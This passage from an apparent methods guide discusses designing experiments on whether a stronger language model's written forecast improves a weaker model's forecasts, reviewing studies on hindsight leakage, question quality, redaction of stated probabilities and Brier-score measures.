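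The spread of the answers supports this explanation. On the flights question, the standard deviation of errors among users of the noisy assistant was a tenth of the control group's. But their median forecast was worse, with an average error of 0.28 compared with the control group's 0.15 when the Bitcoin question is excluded. The noisy assistant seems to have prevented wild guesses while making the typical answer worse. Preventing wild guesses would probably help a weaker model less on yes-or-no questions, because its answers must be between 0% and 100%.

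People also didn't just adopt the forecasts the assistants gave when researchers asked them directly. On the flights question and another about an American share index, the noisy assistant's direct forecasts were worse than the superforecasting assistant's, but its users did better. Their conversations must have given them something else or led them to different estimates.

The overall gain could come from either of two differences, because the control assistant was both a weaker model and unable to give forecasts. No group worked without an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether people did better with one than alone. The researchers think it unlikely that the assistants did harm.

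Schoenegger and colleagues also expected less skilled forecasters to benefit more, but the less skilled half of the sample gained about as much as the more skilled half with either assistant. They measured skill with only a few short questions, so they could have missed a real difference.

### Advice on how to forecast

A written forecast may also demonstrate a method, such as starting from base rates and then adjusting. If models lack such a method, one could simply tell them to use it, without giving them a written forecast. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 prompts that give such instructions against a plain request for a probability, using 100 ForecastBench questions and four models from 2024.

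The main analysis accounted for differences between questions and between models. No prompt significantly improved the Brier score, and two made it worse. Prompting models to use Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability step by step as evidence comes in, raised the score by 0.030, and a prompt called "Propose-Evaluate-Select" raised it by 0.033.

A simpler analysis, which treated all the answers as independent, was more favourable. Two prompts about base rates had gains of 0.019 and 0.016, and a third prompt had a gain of 0.015, all significant after correction for the number of tests. But different models' answers to the same question share an outcome, so they aren't independent, and this analysis probably overstates the evidence.

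In a second study, the researchers combined the more promising prompts and added others from earlier forecasting research and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools. They also included two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 prompts significantly helped. One written by a superforecaster worsened the Brier score by 0.023, so an expert's method may not help a model.

Some of the prompts made the models more confident. With the Bayesian prompt, forecasts were on average 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 points for the plain request. Step-by-step reasoning also raised this distance, to 17.2 points, but did not make the forecasts less accurate, so greater confidence alone doesn't explain why other prompts did.

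The form of a request can also affect forecasting accuracy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models given the same news articles predicted less accurately when they had to present the future as a story than when they answered directly.

These results provide little evidence about whether a full written forecast would help. The prompts in Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues' study contained no facts about the events, and the models had no news to apply the advice to. The models' average Brier scores were between about 0.21 and 0.23, not far below the 0.25 they would have scored by always forecasting 50%. A demonstration of how to use base rates might help a reader more if it included the relevant base rate.

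### The nearest experiments side by side

The table gives gains in Brier score unless it states otherwise, and a negative number means that accuracy fell.

| Study | Who wrote | Who read | Probability visible? | Gain | Explanations that remain open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Schramm, different models | Two other leading models | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.009 with the same notes; 0.008 with divided notes (not significant) | Arguments, facts from training, movement towards the average, chance |
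| Schneider and Schramm, copies | Two copies of the reader | One of the same three models | Yes | −0.007 and −0.001 (neither significant) | Shared errors, nothing new to read, chance |
| Alur and colleagues, reading only | Ten runs of one agent | A supervising model | Yes | 0.003 over one forecast; −0.003 against the mean | Rough averaging, too much weight on outliers |
| Alur and colleagues, with search | Ten runs of one agent | A supervising model | Yes | 0.007 over one forecast; 0.0015 over the mean | New evidence, falling back on the mean, chance |
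| Tiwari and colleagues | A market, crowd or statistical model, with no text | Four openly available models | Yes, and nothing else | 0.0038 | Copying on some questions, reconsidering after seeing the number |
| Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), superforecasting assistant | GPT-4 Turbo | People | On request | 24% less error; 41% without the Bitcoin question | Facts, reasoning, a sense of scale, a better model than the control group's |
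| Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), noisy assistant | GPT-4 Turbo, told to forecast badly | People | On request | 28% less error; 29% without the Bitcoin question | The same, although its forecasts were poor |
| Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) | People and prompt-writing tools, giving general advice | Four models, then six | No | None significant in the main analysis; three prompts did harm, by 0.023 to 0.033 | Too few facts to apply the advice to, or advice the models didn't need |

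## Choosing the questions and fixing what each model knows

An experiment on written forecasts needs questions whose answers neither model already knows. A model may have information from after the forecast date, either from its training data or from a web page. In an ordinary benchmark, this future leakage makes one model look better than it is. Here the stronger model can also pass the information to the weaker model in its written forecast, and the weaker model's improvement will then look like the result of good reasoning.

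### How later news turns into an argument

Suppose the question about the ports bill is dated 1 March, the reader's training data end in January, and the writer's end in July, after the bill failed in June. Even without mentioning the failure, the writer may choose the comparison with three bills in eleven over a more hopeful one because its training data include the outcome. Every fact in the text could then date from before 1 March, but the choice of facts would still depend on the later news. Removing the writer's probability from the text wouldn't solve this.

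Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much models' rationales relied on information from after the forecast date. They split each rationale into single claims, checked when each claim became public, and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. On 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' training data ended, claims from after the forecast date carried 5.2% of the weight for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On 827 questions that resolved later, the figures were between 0.2% and 0.6%. This method can't detect a writer that uses only old facts but selects them with hindsight.

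Even a vague memory of the outcome helps a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction *w* of the way from its honest value to the outcome. If the honest forecast's Brier score is *b*, leakage improves it by

*b* × *w*(2 − *w*)

If a model would have forecast 40% without remembering the outcome, and the event happened, *b* is 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, cuts *b* to 0.09, which gives three quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would. The improvement is largest where the forecast without the memory would have been badly wrong, and those are also the questions on which a reader has the most to gain from a written forecast.

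To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on news-style documents about 988 questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. A few news reports of the outcomes in the writer's training data could therefore improve its score by 0.02, which is as large as a worthwhile gain for the reader.

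### Which dates to trust

Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, mainly to tell users when its answers may be out of date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns against treating that date as a guarantee that the model has no later information. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ended in November, it gave the exact date. This might have been a guess, because the press had discussed the visit in October.

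A model's release date is a safer limit, since its developer can't have trained it on later events. However, a company can update the hidden instructions in its chat product at any time, and these can include later events. The instructions for Claude's app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's stated cutoff.

Researchers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still showed apparent leakage, scoring 0.044 to 0.061 better on the older questions. Models legitimately have more information about events close to their cutoff, and scores alone can't separate the effect of that information from leakage.

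Comparing a model's forecasts with ones that were certainly made without knowledge of the outcomes can help show whether the model already knew the answers. Using archived forecasts that other models had made in real time, the researchers found that GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 greater just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it. Only 60 questions came from before the cutoff.

It is safest to set both the forecast date and the resolution date after the release of both models. If a question has a forecast date in January and resolves in June, the training data of a writer trained on text up to April won't include the outcome, but it will include three months of news from after the forecast date. A newer writer's training data will also cover more of the recent past than an older reader's, so the experimenter should give both models up-to-date background.

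### Live questions, frozen pages and simulated worlds

Experimenters can wait for real events, go back to past ones with a saved copy of the web, or use a simulation.

| Source of questions | Waiting time | Main costs | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live questions | Weeks to months | Time, and checking the outcomes | The research can't be repeated once the web has changed |
| Past questions with frozen pages | None once the pages exist | Collecting the pages, then paying for each model's research | Newer models may know the outcomes |
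| Simulated worlds | None | Running the simulation and the models | Skill in the simulation may not carry over to real events |

Live questions give the best protection against leakage. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes how FutureSearch generated 1,499 questions around the start of October 2025, had models research them later that month, and resolved them in mid-January. Resolving questions carefully by hand took an average of 13 minutes each, even with AI assistance, so the whole set would take about 325 hours.

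FutureSearch saved the research, so it could later test Gemini 3 Pro on evidence that GPT-5 had gathered before Gemini's release. An experimenter can save written forecasts in the same way and show them to new reader models, as long as those models' training data end before the events. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model that searches the live web may also find a prediction market's price and copy it. A writer could then pass that price on to the reader.

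When models forecast past questions, a search engine restricted to pages from before the forecast date can still return later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such date filters on about 390 Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. Google returned at least one page with major leakage for 71% of the questions and a page that gave the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. One page, a database of missile launches, had been online since 2017, but its owners kept updating it until 2023. Another, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran, ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which effectively answered a question about whether one would start by 2024.

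In a test on 93 questions for which Google search results had revealed the answer, nearly all the apparent benefit of research came from leakage. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that had strong or complete leakage.

The company's Bench to the Future 2 uses stored web pages instead of the live web. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues describe keeping 1,417 of the questions from October 2025 and storing about 10,100 pages for each. A forecasting agent, a model that can search and read these pages, takes five or six minutes and costs $0.15 to $0.50 per question, so one pass through the set would cost roughly $210 to $710.

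The saved pages are fixed, but newer models are trained on later data. Liptay and colleagues found leakage in Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, and concluded that they couldn't test it on these questions. An experimenter who wants to use a newer model as the writer will probably need newer pages. The search tool may also leak a little. El Lahib and colleagues note that the original version ranked the saved pages using live Google results, so a page that became important later could appear higher in the list.

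Other projects make such sets easier to renew. *FutureSim* (2026) replays 88 days of news from an archive of 7.36 million articles and blocks web access. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) generates questions for any past date and combines an archive with screened live search. All eight of its agents forecast better with research than without it, unlike gpt-oss-120b with its clean pages. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) puts a model between the agent and the web to block pages that reveal the answer. Such filters can miss leaks. They can also make forecasting too easy, because a page removed for its later updates may originally have contained misleading information that a forecaster at the time would have seen.

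If questions are about a simulated world, no news can leak the answers. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade and fight. The forecaster gets a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities. The researchers then continue the game and score the answers immediately. They could also replay the same game many times with different random events, though they haven't yet done so. The frequency of an outcome would then approximate its true probability, and they could compare each forecast with that probability instead of with a single result that might be due to luck.

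Across 30 models, rankings in the game correlated moderately (0.43) with rankings on ForecastBench's real-world questions from public data series. The correlation was 0.63 for turn 90 but statistically indistinguishable from zero for turns 180 and 210. The game's rule-based players also behave more predictably than governments do.

Nine models that the researchers examined closely had average Brier scores from 0.220 to 0.313, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. A reader near 0.313, the worst score, could therefore improve a lot from a text that only encouraged caution. The experimenter also has to confirm that the writer is the better forecaster in the game, since more capable models do worse on some series, according to *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026). Even a better forecaster may not give better advice, since *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark based on a game,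 reports that how well models forecast doesn't by itself explain how useful their advice is.

### Checking that the reader understood

If a text doesn't help, the reader may have rejected the argument or failed to understand it. To tell which happened with their game reports, Lee and colleagues ask models about facts the reports already contain, such as the size of a treasury at turn 60. All nine models scored below 0.032 (lower is better) on 562 yes-or-no questions, so misreading can't explain most of their poor forecasts, though a much weaker model might misread more often.

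The same check works for a written forecast. After reading about the ports bill, the reader should be able to say when the upper house rises and how many of the eleven earlier bills got through committee. To test whether it followed the reasoning, the experimenter can ask what the writer's method would give if the chance of winning the floor vote were 50%. The answer, about 14%, isn't in the text. It's best to ask a separate copy of the reader these questions, so that they don't draw the forecasting copy's attention to particular parts of the text.

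The reader must also understand the question, since a text can help just by clarifying it. One question in Bench to the Future 2 asked whether Nigerian university staff would declare a strike of at least seven days between 15 October and the end of 2025. A strike had begun on 13 October, but strikes that started before the window didn't count. Claude Opus 4.6 at first concluded the answer was already yes, then noticed the rule, which a weaker reader might have missed.

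The experimenter also needs to know whether the reader's number is its probability of yes or its confidence in its own answer. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) asked models for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then scored the confidence as the probability of yes. It reports that GPT-4.1 got 88% of geopolitical questions right with a Brier score of 0.40. If every yes had come with a probability of at least 0.5 and every no with at most 0.5, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. Some of the numbers were therefore probably GPT-4.1's confidence in a "no". Asking directly for the probability of yes avoids this problem.

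### The same evidence, or a writer that searches

The experimenter can give both models the same evidence or let the writer do its own research. If both models have the same evidence, the experiment measures whether the writer draws better conclusions that the reader can use, although the writer may still add facts from its training. If the writer does its own research, the experiment measures the combined value of its research and judgement, which is closer to what someone who commissions a forecast would receive.

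Letting models do their own research, rather than giving them only research summaries, can change which model forecasts better. Liptay and colleagues compared the Brier scores of four models under both conditions, using summaries prepared by GPT-5.

| Model | Own research | Supplied summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
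| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude was best when it did its own research, but Gemini was best with the summaries. If Claude searches and then writes for a reader that has only the summaries, much of the reader's gain could come from what Claude found. To reduce this problem, the experimenter can save the pages Claude read and give them to the reader both with and without the written forecast.

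Supplied evidence can also make a reader's forecasts worse. In Karkar and Chopra's study, news articles raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions from 40% to 68% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment questions from 68% to 40%. Each category had only 25 questions, so the figures are rough, but the models' explanations show how the news could mislead them. One model was asked whether applications for "MATS" would open in March. It correctly took MATS to be an academic programme, but after reading the news it decided MATS was a trucking show. If the evidence misleads the reader, a written forecast may appear to help when it only corrects the errors the evidence caused. The experimenter should therefore also record the reader's forecast without the evidence or the written forecast.

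General forecasting advice can also distort the comparison. With the same summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.129 when its prompt included forecasting tips. Similar prompts hadn't helped the older models in Schoenegger and colleagues' study, but those models had no news to apply the tips to. If the reader gets such tips only through the written forecast, the forecast will seem to contain more insight into the event than it does.

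### Questions that can show a gain

If the reader already assigns a 97% probability to an event that happens, its Brier score is 0.0009, and no text can improve that score by more than 0.0009. So including too many easy questions will hide a real benefit.

To correct this, the experimenter can select questions to which the reader gave a probability between, say, 10% and 90% in a separate trial run. This selection doesn't use the outcomes. The experimenter shouldn't select questions that the reader got wrong, because its answers vary from run to run and a second attempt on those questions would probably score better even without a text.

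A wrong forecast doesn't prove that a question was hard to judge. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 questions that had given Gemini 3 Pro trouble. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of those questions may have been too hard for the model, while others may have had outcomes that no forecaster could reasonably have expected.

Questions that depend on the same event provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count by Karger and colleagues in which half of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from a single database of armed conflict. FutureSearch's 1,499 questions included 121 about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and one correct guess about a ceasefire could have improved many of those forecasts. The game benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions about the future but only 11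 worlds, so a single early war could affect hundreds of questions.

Removing duplicates doesn't solve this, because questions with different wording can still depend on the same event, such as a ceasefire. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several separate periods with different forecast dates, so that an event such as an election is unknown in only one of them. The experimenter should also record which questions share an event, since this affects how many questions are needed.

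### Errors in writing and resolving questions

Automatic systems can now produce many questions. FutureSearch's system started with 2,500 news articles and company reports, wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after checking their quality and removing duplicates. From a sample of 100, the company estimated that about 4% of the final questions were impossible to resolve properly, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. But experts who reviewed another sample judged 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed and 17% trivial or uninteresting.

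In the sample of 100, the automatic resolver gave two wrong answers and failed to cancel two bad questions. Even a low error rate can matter when a text makes the reader more confident. Suppose the text moves the reader from 80% to 95% on events that happen, a gain of 0.0375 per question. If the resolver wrongly records 2% of these events as not having happened, the measured gain falls to 0.0315. At 5%, it falls to 0.0225.

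The mistakes are also systematic. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* reports that resolvers have trouble with databases that require a search form, and with obscure events that may have happened without news coverage. If the writer and the resolver are the same model, they may also misread a question in the same way, and the reader would score better by adopting the misreading. A different model, or a person, should check at least a sample of the outcomes.

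A question's inclusion in a set of resolved questions can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster that knows the question had resolved by 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. The remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the experiment.

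### Signs of a faulty question set

A question set may be flawed if a simple program can predict the outcomes from the wording. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions that other researchers had generated from news articles. Some of those questions were so specific that nobody would have asked them in advance, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit.

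On some question sets, a model can also score better just by lowering all its forecasts. Only 29% of FutureSearch's questions resolved yes, partly because institutions rarely do within three months what they have announced, but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. For a model that averaged 40%, subtracting 11 percentage points from every forecast would improve the Brier score by about 0.012. If a similar adjustment to the reader's unaided forecasts produces most of the gain that came from reading the text, the reader has mainly learned how often questions in this set resolve yes.

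More capable models should usually score better. On FutureSearch's questions, where lower scores are better, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. If models of clearly different ability score about the same, the questions may be too easy or too dependent on luck, or the recorded outcomes may contain too many errors.

If the writer does especially well on questions where prediction markets were badly wrong, leakage may be the reason, since it has its largest effect on surprising outcomes. The experimenter can search the writer's texts for facts from after the forecast date, then repeat the test on questions dated after both models' release. If the reader's gain disappears when one topic or one month is left out, the result may depend on a single event that the writer happened to get right.

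## Separating the reasoning from the probability and the facts

To find out which part of a written forecast helps, the experimenter can give fresh copies of the weaker model different parts of the text on the same questions. Other copies get either no text or text that should not help, to show how much of the gain would have appeared anyway.

### Seven conditions and an invented result

The table shows results for seven conditions in an invented experiment on 400 questions. The writer's own mean Brier score is 0.140.

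| Condition | What the reader sees besides the question | Rival explanation it tests | Reader's Brier score | Reader gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | Nothing | The reader was already this good | 0.190 | – |
| Own second draft | A forecast the reader wrote earlier | A second attempt is enough | 0.185 | 0.005 |
| Unrelated text | A text of equal length on another subject | Any long, serious text changes the answer | 0.192 | −0.002 |
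| Facts only | The facts from the written forecast | The writer's research is enough | 0.170 | 0.020 |
| Number only | The writer's probability | The reader only copies | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Redacted forecast | The text without its probabilities and conclusion | The text helps only because it states the number | 0.155 | 0.035 |
| Full forecast | Everything | – | 0.143 | 0.047 |

In the second-draft condition, the reader writes a forecast about as long as the writer's, and a fresh copy of the reader reads it and answers again. The experimenter should introduce both forecasts in the same words, because a reader told that a text comes from a stronger model may defer to it. The second draft gains only 0.005 here, so a further round of thinking explains little of the improvement.

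A long text on any subject might also distract the reader or make it more cautious, which an unrelated text can test for. The best choice is one of the writer's forecasts on a distant topic, because it has the same tone as the real one. The experimenter should remove its probabilities, since a stray "20%" could influence the reader's answer. Zhu and colleagues used a similar control in their training experiment. When they replaced each rationale with blank filler of the same length, the harm that rationales had caused on some tasks disappeared, so it must have come from the rationales' content.

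For the facts-only condition, the experimenter lists the text's factual claims and leaves out what the writer infers from them. For the ports bill, the list would include the dates, the figure of three bills in eleven and the disagreement between the coalition parties. But choosing those eleven bills as the comparison took judgement, so the list still contains some of the writer's reasoning. To measure how much this selection helps, the experimenter could give another copy of the reader all the pages the writer read.

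Redacting the forecast of the ports bill would remove the 20%, the 70% estimate for the floor vote, the multiplication and the closing remark about "no serious path". It would leave the explanation that the bill has to get through committee before the recess and then win a vote. The reader would have to estimate the chance of winning the vote and work out how to combine the two steps.

### What each comparison shows

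The full forecast beats the writer's probability alone by 0.002, and with 400 questions, a difference this small could easily be chance. If someone can simply pass on the probability, adding the text would help almost not at all.

The reader may still be able to use the reasoning. The writer's probability already sums up its facts and argument, so a reader that has the number has less to gain from either. A reader that copied the number exactly would score 0.140, only 0.005 better than the number-only condition. To do better than 0.140, the reader would have to correct some of the writer's mistakes.

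The redacted forecast beats the facts alone by 0.015. Both versions contain the writer's facts and neither states the writer's probability, so this difference is the best evidence in the table that the argument helped. That inference holds only if the reader can't work out the probability from the wording. The redacted forecast's gain over the reader alone is larger, 0.035, but it includes the benefit of the facts.

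The experimenter can't split the full forecast's gain into separate shares for the facts, the number and the argument. The gains from the facts and the number add up to 0.065, more than the 0.047 from the full text, because the number already reflects the facts. An eighth condition, with the number and the facts together, would show whether the argument adds anything to them. It would add nothing if that condition also scored 0.143.

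### How far copying a price goes

The market questions on ForecastBench show why the number-only condition matters, because the benchmark's own models would have scored better by copying the market price they were shown. Dominus calls the score from copying that price the "copier line". In August 2026, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries had scored no better than the copier line. Cassi's system was 5.67 points above it on the Brier Index, and the superforecasters were 4.67 points above it.

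Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts individually. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. However, the test used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is a harder standard than the price in the prompts. The price in the prompts was ten days older and had a worse Brier score (0.0843 against 0.0767 on the questions where both are known), so some of the 442 may have been at least as accurate as the price in their prompts.

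Many forecasts were also very close to the market price. For one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67% were within half a percentage point of it. Dominus warns that this does not prove copying. About half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and forecasters who never saw the price would often agree with it on those questions. Only the paired runs, in which the same models answered with and without the price, show how seeing it changed their forecasts.

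The copier line in an experiment on written forecasts is the writer's score. In the invented example, the full forecast improves the reader's score by 0.047, slightly less than the 0.050 improvement from copying the writer.

### When the text gives the answer away

Researchers who study models' explanations have dealt with answer leakage for years. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a small model, the simulator, use another model's explanations to predict that model's answers, whether right or wrong. This is similar to guessing a writer's probability.

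The simulator made one prediction from the question, one from the explanation and one from both. If it could predict the answer from the explanation alone, the researchers counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated how much the explanation improved on the question alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and gave the two groups equal weight:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)

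Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other ten lower it from 60% to 50%. The ordinary average gain is 35 percentage points, but the adjusted gain is 15.

On CommonsenseQA, the adjustment reversed the ranking of explanations written by one model and those written by people. The simulator predicted 92% of answers with the model's explanations and 90% with the human ones, but after the adjustment the model's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human ones 14.7.

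A small model can miss leaks, though. The researchers tried the simulator's task themselves on 600 examples, and they could identify the answer from the explanation alone in 87 of the 214 cases that the simulator had classed as non-leaking. Asking people to rate the explanations wouldn't have solved the problem, because whether an explanation leaked was the best predictor of its rating.

The adjusted measure is also undefined if every explanation leaks, since one of the two groups is then empty. *REV* (2022) avoids the grouping and measures how much information a rationale adds beyond a sentence that merely combines the question with its answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *RORA* that restating the answer could still raise a text's score on this measure and others. On StrategyQA, one older measure scored texts that only stated the answer at 0.406 and relevant facts that people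 had collected at 0.138.

In Jiang and colleagues' own method, a small model finds the words that reveal the answer. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and a third learns to judge the rationale without relying on them. With this method, the bare answers scored 0.038 and the facts scored 0.115.

The researchers rewrote the revealing words because gaps can also be revealing. If a redacted sentence reads "the committee [gap] approve the bill", the verb form suggests that the missing words were "did not". It is therefore better to remove or rewrite whole sentences in a written forecast than to black out single words.

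### What readers do when the answer is missing

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) come closest to testing a redacted forecast. They told OpenAI's o4-mini to delete every sentence that stated an answer and leave the rest unchanged. Other models then used the edited reasoning to answer 100 medical calculation questions. The table shows their accuracy when the reasoning came from GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 43% on its own.

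| Reader | No text | Answer removed | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| OpenThinker, 7 billion | 18% | 44% | 40% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 36% | 40% | 42% |
| DAPO-Qwen, 32 billion | 38% | 44% | 39% |

The smallest reader lost 13 points of its 29-point gain when the answer was removed. The other three readers' scores changed by only a few points, which means little on 100 questions. A reader that is far weaker than its writer may therefore depend more on the stated conclusion. The prompt removed only sentences that gave the answer, so the text could still have contained an almost finished calculation.

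It also matters whether the weaker model is allowed to reason before it answers. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models a stronger model's reasoning in portions, as Roytburg and colleagues had done. They recorded when each weaker model first gave the right answer to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. When the models had to answer at once, 94.5% of these first correct answers came only after the answer had appeared in the reasoning they were given. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before the answer appeared.

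Some of those early successes were on problems that the readers could have solved alone. But the researchers also found 494 cases in which the reader needed the text and succeeded before the answer appeared. A language model sorted these by the kind of help the text had given. Suggesting an approach and providing part of the calculation each accounted for nearly half. Someone testing written forecasts should therefore let the reader reason before answering, in every condition. Otherwise the experiment may mainly test whether the reader can find a number in the text.

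Partial answers can reveal the final answer too. Cheng and colleagues also used logic puzzles whose solutions have many components. When readers that had to answer immediately first got a whole puzzle right, an average of 83% of its components had already appeared. Similarly, if a forecast states a probability for each step, the reader only has to multiply them to get the final probability. The redacted version of the ports bill forecast therefore also omits the 70%.

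Leakage may matter less for comparing writers than these results suggest. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded every portion in which the answer had already appeared, the new ranking of writers had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original. But their detector checked only for the correct answer itself and would have missed a hint.

How the experimenter asks for the forecast may also affect how hard it is to redact. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models shown the answer before they write a solution tend to state it early and then argue towards it. The problems were in maths, but a writer asked for its probability before its argument might do the same, so it seems safer to ask for the argument first.

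### Guessing the missing probability

The experimenter can check a redaction by asking another model to guess the writer's probability from the redacted text. A capable model is best because it will find clues that a weaker one would miss. It should also guess from the question alone and from the question with the facts, since a good forecaster will often guess close to the writer's probability without the redacted text.

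Suppose that in the invented experiment the guesses miss the writer's probability by an average of 18 percentage points with the question alone, 12 with the facts and 5 with the redacted text. The redacted text then still reveals much of what the experimenter tried to hide. To find out whether the clues are in the tone or the argument, the experimenter can remove words such as "only" and "unlikely" and have the model guess again. If the average miss rises from 5 points to 11, most of the leak came from those words, and the reader should get the plainer version.

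The experimenter can also group the questions by how accurate the guess was, as Hase and colleagues did. Suppose the guess is within 5 points of the writer's probability on 300 questions and further away on the other 100. The redacted forecast beats the facts by 0.018 in the first group and 0.006 in the second, an average of 0.015 over all 400 questions. Weighting the two groups equally gives 0.012.

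The gain was 0.006 on questions where the missing number was hard to recover. This may understate the value of a good argument, because the number can be hard to guess when the writer argued badly. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison suggests leakage but can't measure it exactly.

### Testing the reader on a different question

This check arguably penalises good writing, because a sound argument should lead a careful reader to its conclusion. If the ports bill must get through a committee that passed only three of eleven such bills in time, and then win a vote, its chance is probably below 27%. Anyone who follows the reasoning can work this out, and the writer can't hide it without removing the argument. Hase and colleagues also don't consider an explanation bad because it leaks. They estimate that 85% of the human explanations in one of their datasets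 leak, and 97% in another.

The best reply is to test the reader on other questions about the same subject that the writer's conclusion does not answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) uses a related method. A student model is trained with a teacher model's explanations, then predicts the teacher's answers to new cases without explanations, so it has no explanation to copy the answer from.

The reader might see the full written forecast about the ports bill and then a question about a fisheries bill that reached the upper house on the same day. According to the background given with the new question, the fisheries committee got eight of its last ten bills through within fifteen weeks, and both coalition parties support this one. A reader that has learned the method would notice that the recess sets the real deadline, multiply 80% for the committee by perhaps 95% for the vote, and answer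 76%. If 76% is right, copying the 20% from the ports forecast instead would add about 0.31 to the expected Brier score.

The new question must not depend logically on the old one. For example, approval of the ports bill by 31 December can't be less likely than approval by 30 June, so the reader could use the writer's 20% for June as a minimum for December. It also helps if some related questions have higher probabilities than the original and some have lower ones. Otherwise a reader could improve just by becoming more pessimistic about parliament.

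The controls are still necessary, because facts can be useful for more than one question. The date of the recess matters for both bills, and a reader given only the facts about the ports bill would also have that date. The experimenter should compare the full text with the facts alone, and with the number alone, on the related questions as well. If the full text does best, the reader has probably learned something about how to forecast such bills.

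Any gain on related questions is likely to be small. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, explained examples helped the student on new questions only slightly more than examples with answers alone. If no gain appears, the reader may still have followed the original argument, because the argument may have depended on details of the ports bill or the reader may be too weak to apply it to another case.

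## Scoring the reader's gain

The reader gain and the share of gap recovered both measure how much a written forecast improved the reader's score. The *weight on advice* measures how far the reader moved towards the writer's probability, whether or not the move helped. If *r* is the reader's probability alone, *a* its probability after reading, *w* the writer's probability and *o* the outcome, then

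reader gain = mean of (*r* − *o*)² − mean of (*a* − *o*)²

share of gap recovered = reader gain / [mean of (*r* − *o*)² − mean of (*w* − *o*)²]

weight on advice = (*a* − *r*) / (*w* − *r*)

In the invented experiment with 400 questions, the reader scores 0.190 alone and the writer scores 0.140, so the gap is 0.050. The full forecast gives the reader a gain of 0.047, which is 94% of the gap. The number alone recovers 90%, the redacted forecast 70% and the facts 40%. These percentages mean little if the two models score almost the same, because the gain is then divided by a gap close to zero.

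### What one move is worth

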